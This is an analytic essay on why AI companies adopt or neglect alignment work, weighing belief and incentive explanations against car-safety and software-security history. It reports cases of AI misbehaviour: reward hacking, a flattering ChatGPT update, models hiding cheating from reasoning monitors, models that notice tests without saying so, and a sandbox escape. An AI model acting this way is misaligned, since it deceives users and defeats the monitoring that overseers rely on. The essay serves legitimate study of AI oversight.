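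Developers have fully adopted this method. They have kept using it and have added ratings from other models and automatic tests. But this is weak evidence that they came to share the concern that motivated it. A company that cared only about sales would also have had reason to adopt it, because customers prefer a model that follows instructions.

The method also left the harder part of the problem unsolved, because people sometimes reward behavior that looks good to them but isn't. In the 2017 experiments, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update, trained partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, because it flattered them.

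### Safety scores that rise with capability

If the most popular safety method also makes models more capable, it is hard to tell how much safety progress is separate from general progress. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *Safetywashing*. They collected many models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled them so that every test had the same average and spread. They then combined the tests into a single capability score using principal component analysis, which weights the tests to separate the models as much as possible, and checked whether each safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order as this score.

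Here is how that last step works for five invented models and two invented safety benchmarks, where 1 is the best rank:

| Model | Capability | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The rank correlation is 1 − 6*S* / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *S* is the sum of the squared differences in rank. *S* is 2 for X and 14 for Y, which gives correlations of 0.9 and 0.3. A company could improve its score on X just by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

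More capable models tended to score better on several well-known benchmarks, including one that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions and one that tests moral judgment. Other benchmarks didn't show this pattern, and on a test of knowledge useful for building weapons, more capable models were generally more dangerous. Ren and colleagues wanted safety researchers to concentrate on properties that don't improve automatically as models become more capable.

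One reply is that a safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate with general capability. A hospital choosing between two models needs to know which one invents fewer drug doses, whatever the reason. The correlation may also arise because the companies with the most capable models do the most safety training. And a pattern among past models may not hold for the next one, so somebody has to keep measuring. I think this reply justifies the benchmarks, but not the claim that a higher score proves safety research is working.

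### Monitoring what models think

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search it for signs of cheating. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI penalised a model for writing about cheating while it trained on programming tasks. The model often went on cheating but stopped mentioning its plans, so monitoring its reasoning missed much of the cheating. They advised developers not to put strong pressure on the written reasoning during training. Leaving it alone takes developers little effort and preserves a useful way to detect cheating.

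Monitoring a model's written reasoning is becoming less effective. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, used to aim mainly at a complete account of how neural networks work. That has proved difficult, and the team now puts more effort into research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made by December 2025.

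Translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two copies of the model being studied. One copy turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards them for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about what the model was doing.

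Anthropic used this tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. That matters because a model might behave better during a test than afterwards. The tool's training doesn't require its descriptions to be true, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods. According to Lindsey, such tools are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

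Companies have good reasons to adopt monitoring, since a model that hacks other people's systems creates legal and commercial problems for them. Specialists also favour it. In *Expert Survey*, 53 experts rated 105 areas of safety and security research for importance and tractability, and early warning and monitoring were among the most promising.

### Pauses and reviews at OpenAI

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the first pause, in August, followed an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* mentions the security incident involving Hugging Face and early evidence that the hacking ability of its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold. The second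 pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

OpenAI now runs its most advanced training without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

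OpenAI is also working towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to run. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those fields. The company offered some initial guidelines and was still working on a framework.

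The containment measures are probably the most likely to last, because engineers have built them into the training system and removing them would take a deliberate decision. The reviews are harder to judge from outside. A review that delayed a finished model for months would be better evidence than a description of the procedure.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. In February 2026, the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

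The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* described the pressure behind such decisions, writing that every company faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow." Anthropic found other commitments easier to keep. In the same month that it dropped the pause commitments, it set itself the goal of matching or outperforming the outsiders it pays to find ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters. This goal did not require the company to delay a model, and Anthropic met it in October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

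On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company would spend at least six weeks improving security and alignment, and wait longer if it wasn't satisfied. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to safety and security work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). General release of new frontier models is on hold until the company improves its filters against misuse.

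Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem alarmed. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, though a newly listed stock can move that much for many reasons.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate how much time these measures gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the results in a table, which also covers a waiting period during which a company doesn't use a new AI model for research on making AI more capable. Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment, and Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days.

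| Measure | Median delay in the model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks until AI can do all AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all office work |
| 60–90-day wait after every new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months respectively |

A six-week delay can shrink to a few days because smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, so the later run can start with better methods. Amodei accepts that this research will make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. Lifland thinks the model's figure is slightly too low. The waiting periods add up because they apply to one model after another.

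Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated somewhat longer delays for a later milestone, superintelligence, which a 14-day wait would push back by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result is not independent confirmation. All these figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how fast AI will improve itself.

Critics wanted much more. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The delay was mainly meant to give people time to work on security and alignment, and 100 engineers could do a lot in six weeks. As a way of postponing dangerous AI, though, the delay looks very weak. Outsiders can't tell whether the time was well spent until Anthropic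 publishes what the engineers achieved. Anthropic has accepted the concern, since it gave up something for safety, but one delay and an experimental wait don't yet amount to adoption.

### Auditors and competitors

Outside scrutiny was limited but has increased. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that the reviewers worked only from the company's own report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. The company has since begun working with embedded evaluators, who are supposed to have roughly the same access as an employee. METR also reviewed internal data and interviewed staff for a separate study. It estimated that Anthropic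 was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord advocated steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators.

Competition for staff may also spread safety measures. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then "become much more interested" in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence at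 the same time. Recruitment can probably spread a practice that requires little sacrifice, such as publishing a risk report, but it is less likely to persuade a competitor to give up its lead.

### Safety's share of papers and staff

Safety is still a small part of AI research. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated that it made up about 2% of AI research papers from 2017 to 2022, even though the number of safety papers roughly quadrupled. That count is now old and misses work that companies don't publish.

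There is no good current figure for staff. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, but he gave no number. The transfer of more than 100 people is more informative, but it can't be converted to a share without knowing how many people remained on the teams they left.

A published figure for the share of computing power a company gives to alignment work is useful only if someone can check it. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI, to be used over four years. It disbanded the team less than a year later, after the team's two leaders resigned. *Fortune* reported that the team never received the promised computing power.

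## What the comparison predicts for alignment work

OpenAI's leaders knew the arguments for alignment when they promised the company's researchers computing power, which the researchers reportedly never received. Two simple models explain why engineers and companies might neglect alignment, and they imply different ways to change that.

In the belief model, engineers neglect alignment because they don't know the arguments for it, and they will work differently once somebody explains why a capable system might resist shutdown. In the incentive model, whether engineers take up alignment work depends on four conditions, whatever they believe: the harm is visible, they have a usable measure of it, the remedy barely compromises the product, and somebody outside the company can penalize inaction.

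### Evidence for each model

The belief model has some support, since Field found that researchers who know alignment terms tend to worry more. Anthropic's six-week delay also fits this model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as writing that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. A strict version of the incentive model wouldn't have predicted a costly delay without such an incident.

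The best evidence for the incentive model comes from pedestrian safety, where American manufacturers design cars to pass Europe's tests but had no such test at home. They knew the same facts about injuries in both markets, so ignorance can't explain the difference.

The behavior of AI company leaders is also hard to explain with the belief model. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that Sam Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10–25% and have kept building AI. They may believe that someone less careful would otherwise build advanced AI first. If so, knowing the arguments doesn't determine how a person will act on them.

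Published research mostly supports the incentive model too. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers, which they defined narrowly as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, rose from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The share more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, after the release of ChatGPT and the statement on extinction, so either model could explain the growth.

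The choice of topics is more informative. Interpretability, alignment training and attacks on models' safeguards made up 72% of the safety papers. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers were mainly about scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or controlling untrusted models. If arguments about catastrophe determined what researchers worked on, there would probably be more of these papers. Almost 94% of the safety papers used automated metrics, which suggests that researchers prefer problems they can score. Companies publish some of their work outside these conferences, though, so the count of 28 may understate how much work is done on the neglected topics.

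Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by type of research. The largest category, at 39%, was better use of human feedback, which also makes products more useful. They then used companies' incentives to forecast future work, asking whether each type of research would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or improve its products. They expected companies to do somewhat more work on honesty and on controlling untrusted models, but expected little growth in "model organisms", which are small models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise misaligned in order to study them.

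Silva and Oduro's data only partly match those forecasts. Through 2025 the ten conferences had published only three papers mainly about model organisms, as Delaney and colleagues would have expected, but only two about control, fewer than they would have expected. This isn't a fair test, because the forecasts were about companies and most conference papers come from elsewhere. Delaney and colleagues also allowed that Anthropic, whose researchers had pioneered model organisms, might continue working on them against its incentives.

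### An experiment that would separate them

An observation can distinguish the models only if beliefs change while incentives stay the same, or the reverse. Suppose a large company randomly divides 80 product teams into four groups of 20. One group spends a day with a respected colleague, discussing how AI models can hide misbehaviour. Another gets a new rule that nothing ships without a signed report of tests for such misbehaviour. The third group gets both and the fourth gets neither. A year later, outsiders count the teams in each group that have delayed or changed a product because of a test.

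If two teams did so in the group that got neither, a count of eight after the discussion and three under the rule would favour the belief model. The opposite result would favour the incentive model. If each measure alone produced three and the two together produced twelve, neither would have much effect without the other. Microsoft's history suggests this last result, since its security specialists already knew what to do before customers' anger gave them the authority to do it.

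Nobody has run this experiment. Field came closest by randomly assigning readings, but he measured opinions a few minutes later instead of work a year later.

### Scoring the earlier cases

The table below scores five cases from car making, software and machine learning on the incentive model's conditions. A condition scores 0 if absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present.

| Case | Visible harm | Usable measure | Low cost to product | Outside enforcement | Total | Uptake |
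|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashworthiness in the US after 1966 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 | High |
| Software security at large companies after 2001 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | High |
| Fairness testing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Partial |
| Impact statements at NeurIPS in 2020 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Most authors wrote one, with little sign that research changed |
| The trolley problem as a specification for cars | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Very low |

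Fairness testing gets a 1 for its measures because engineers have many, but they conflict. Impact statements get a 1 for enforcement because NeurIPS required a statement but accepted almost anything. The trolley problem's only point comes from Germany's ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics. Engineers had good reasons not to design cars around trolley cases, so low uptake isn't always a failure.

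Uptake broadly rises with the total, but this is weak evidence because there are only five cases, and anyone who scores them already knows the outcomes and can turn a doubtful 1 into a 0. A better test would ask people who don't know the histories to score 30 technologies from descriptions that omit the outcomes.

Such a test should include genetic engineering, which fits the model badly. In the early 1970s, biologists stopped some experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, before the work had harmed anyone. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the success of such pauses mainly to public funding, which gives agencies power over what scientists do, and to small, close-knit groups of researchers. Strong outside control was apparently enough to bring about a pause, even without visible harm. AI companies raise their own money, so no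 funding agency has that power over them.

### Five predictions

Alignment work can get its scores before anyone knows the outcome.

| Part of alignment work | Visible harm | Usable measure | Low cost to product | Outside enforcement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Detecting misbehaviour in tests | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Oversight that slows release | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
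| Whether to build a system at all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Users notice at once when a chatbot ignores their instructions, and they can switch to a competitor. The incentive model predicts that every successful developer will train for following instructions, including developers whose leaders think talk of extinction is absurd. On 31 December 2027, the makers of the ten chatbots that users rate highest should all still be training on ratings of answers, from people or other models. The prediction fails if even one reports having dropped such ratings. It has about a 95% chance of coming true, so a failure would be more informative than a success.

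Detecting misbehaviour scores 2 for visible harm because models broke into real companies' systems in 2026. It scores only 1 for its measures because models can sometimes tell when they are in a test. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have accepted a White House accord on safety. There is about a 70% chance that, by the end of 2027, at least four of these six companies will have published results of tests for deception or sabotage on their most capable model. If only the companies whose leaders talk most about catastrophe publish such results, that would support the belief model.

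Oversight that slows release does much worse. Nobody can measure how much safety a month's delay adds, but the drawbacks are obvious. There is about a 75% chance that, before the end of 2027, none of the six companies will hold back a training run or a finished model for more than 90 days over alignment, unless an incident comes first or a government requires it. Anthropic could soon prove this wrong, if its postponed training run still hasn't begun on 1 March 2027 and the company gives alignment as a reason.

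The accord allows another early check. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that the companies agreed, under a nonbinding accord, to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January. Hiring an auditor costs the companies little, and the public can easily check whether they have done it. There is about a 75% chance that, by 30 June 2027, at least five of the six companies will have announced an auditor and none will have given its auditor the power to stop a release.

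The question of whether to build a system at all scores zero. There is about a 95% chance that, before the end of 2028, none of the six companies will choose to stop training more capable general models for a full year. Amodei describes having once faced a "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all," and he concluded that the risks depend on how people build AI. Lifland quotes him as promising that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. If a company kept such a promise while its rivals continued, that would be the best possible evidence for the belief model.

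### Founders who already feared the risk

The comparison with car companies may underestimate how much alignment work AI companies will do, because car companies weren't founded by people who feared cars. Delaney and colleagues point out that a desire to reduce large-scale risks helped motivate the founding of all three AI companies they studied. But they left the founders' values out of their forecasts, because it was unclear which research those values would favour and because companies may care more about profit as the stakes grow.

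Founders' beliefs probably do influence whether a company makes small sacrifices. They are a plausible reason why Anthropic accepted a six-week delay and why it studied deceptive models before anyone required it to. But people with the same fears can draw opposite conclusions. Amodei considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. Lifland and his colleagues want one as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. More information about the danger is unlikely to settle this dispute, because they disagree mainly about what China would do and how many years alignment would take.

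### If the worst harm comes first

Car safety improved because investigators could study thousands of crashes, and no single crash threatened the whole country. If an AI system escaped human control, there might be no one able to write regulations afterwards.

The British scholar David Collingridge described a more general form of this problem in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change how it develops, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). For example, regulators began to clean up car exhaust only after millions of polluting cars were on the road.

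Some industries have managed rare disasters better than this suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts civil aviation and nuclear power as successes because they use several layers of protection and carefully track non-fatal failures. Both have standard designs or relatively few sites, run by competent organisations. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, which should help, and they had several minor disasters to study in 2026. Unlike a plane, however, a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, so small failures give poor warning if the most dangerous models are also the best at avoiding them.

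The incentive model could be right despite this objection, because it predicts what companies will adopt, and they may well adopt too little. If the model is right and the worst harm comes without warning, companies will adopt the costly precautions only after the harm those precautions were supposed to prevent.

To manage the dilemma, Collingridge advised people to keep several options open and to prefer technologies whose mistakes are quick and cheap to correct. He distrusted projects that needed long preparation, huge units, a lot of capital or specialised infrastructure. He also thought that competition between companies or countries could leave everyone improving the same technology instead of considering alternatives.

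By these standards, a single AI model is fairly easy to correct, as OpenAI showed when it withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered users. The industry around it is much harder to redirect because it has enormous data centres, investors, and customers who depend on the product. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions the dilemma's assumptions about timing, knowledge and power, and AI gives some reason to doubt them. Companies release new models every few months, so they get many early stages and start each with some knowledge from the last.

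### Automated research and slow laws

AI systems now do part of the research, so engineers' beliefs may matter less. An agent that can write 200 safety tests overnight reduces the work of testing, so the incentive model predicts more testing. But someone still has to decide whether to delay a product that fails 12 of those tests, and automation doesn't reduce the cost of a delay. The tests may also become harder to trust if a model helps write tests that will later be used on it.

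Lifland and his colleagues call companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI "nebulous," and don't expect anyone to learn within a year or two how to align superintelligence with high confidence. If automated research moves much faster than they expect, predictions about the end of 2027 may concern systems and companies very different from today's. The predictions for early 2027 are less likely to have this problem.

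Law may also be too slow to provide outside enforcement. Writers on technology policy call this the "pacing problem," and *The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma, technological determinism* (2018) connects it to Collingridge's dilemma and to increasingly dysfunctional government. The White House accord shows that governments can act quickly. Companies signed it in September and face their first deadlines in December. But it was quick partly because it was weak, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation.

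*Social Control of Technological Risks* offers some reassurance from environmental law, where controls have often lagged behind a technology and then caught up. That works only if the damage in the meantime is gradual and reversible, which people who fear losing control of AI doubt. Enforcement can also come from customers. Microsoft's customers moved faster than Congress in 2001, and large buyers of AI could demand test results in their contracts this year.

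### Whose concerns alignment represents

Genus and Stirling object that Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology. Critics of AI safety raise a similar question. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe the field as an "epistemic community," a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They trace its ideas to effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future.

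Their opening example is an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group on AI risk, follows the online forums, takes a job building language models, and reads the community's safety papers in her spare time. Neither model includes this path. The company hired someone who already took AI risk seriously, so nobody had to persuade a sceptical engineer or change the company's incentives. If alignment work spreads mainly this way, its supporters should be concentrated among recent recruits, and colleagues who joined earlier should have changed their views little. A company could check this quickly with an anonymous survey.

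A close community can build a field quickly, but its members may also share mistakes. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues found that the field relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that everyone in it risks coming to think alike. They propose that researchers publish enough for outsiders to verify their claims. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* similarly suggests that the field escaped academia's drawbacks but also lost some of its strengths. As an older example of the danger, Genus and Stirling describe how one scientist, Kehoe, dominated research on lead in the environment in the 1930s, and his findings led to a wrong limit for safe exposure.

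Silva and Oduro argue that alignment's idea of catastrophe leaves out harm to Black people. Of the 2,182 safety papers they found, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Only 11% mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. In several studies, researchers had found that filters for toxic language, or alignment training, worked badly for speakers of African American English, but they presented this as an ethical problem instead of a safety failure.

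Silva and Oduro acknowledge that part of this result comes from their definitions, because they classed most work on social bias as ethics from the start. They also read only titles and abstracts. Someone could reply that the two fields simply divide the work, since the conferences published almost as many ethics papers as safety papers in 2025.

That reply is weaker inside companies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing, while research on ethics and bias had become almost entirely academic. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes matters such as medical use, persuasion or misinformation. Strauss and colleagues suspect the companies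 have commercial motives, because studying their products' harms may produce evidence for a lawsuit. The universities' share is perhaps low because they can't see how people use the products.

Most companies' safety policies have a similar gap. They set thresholds for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for discrimination. Silva and Oduro found two exceptions, Nvidia and Cohere. Nvidia's policy requires an independent ethics committee to review "unlawful discrimination at scale". Discrimination is already illegal in many of the settings where companies sell AI, and engineers know how to measure it. The incentive model therefore predicts that companies are more likely to take up work on discrimination than most alignment work, if someone enforces the law.
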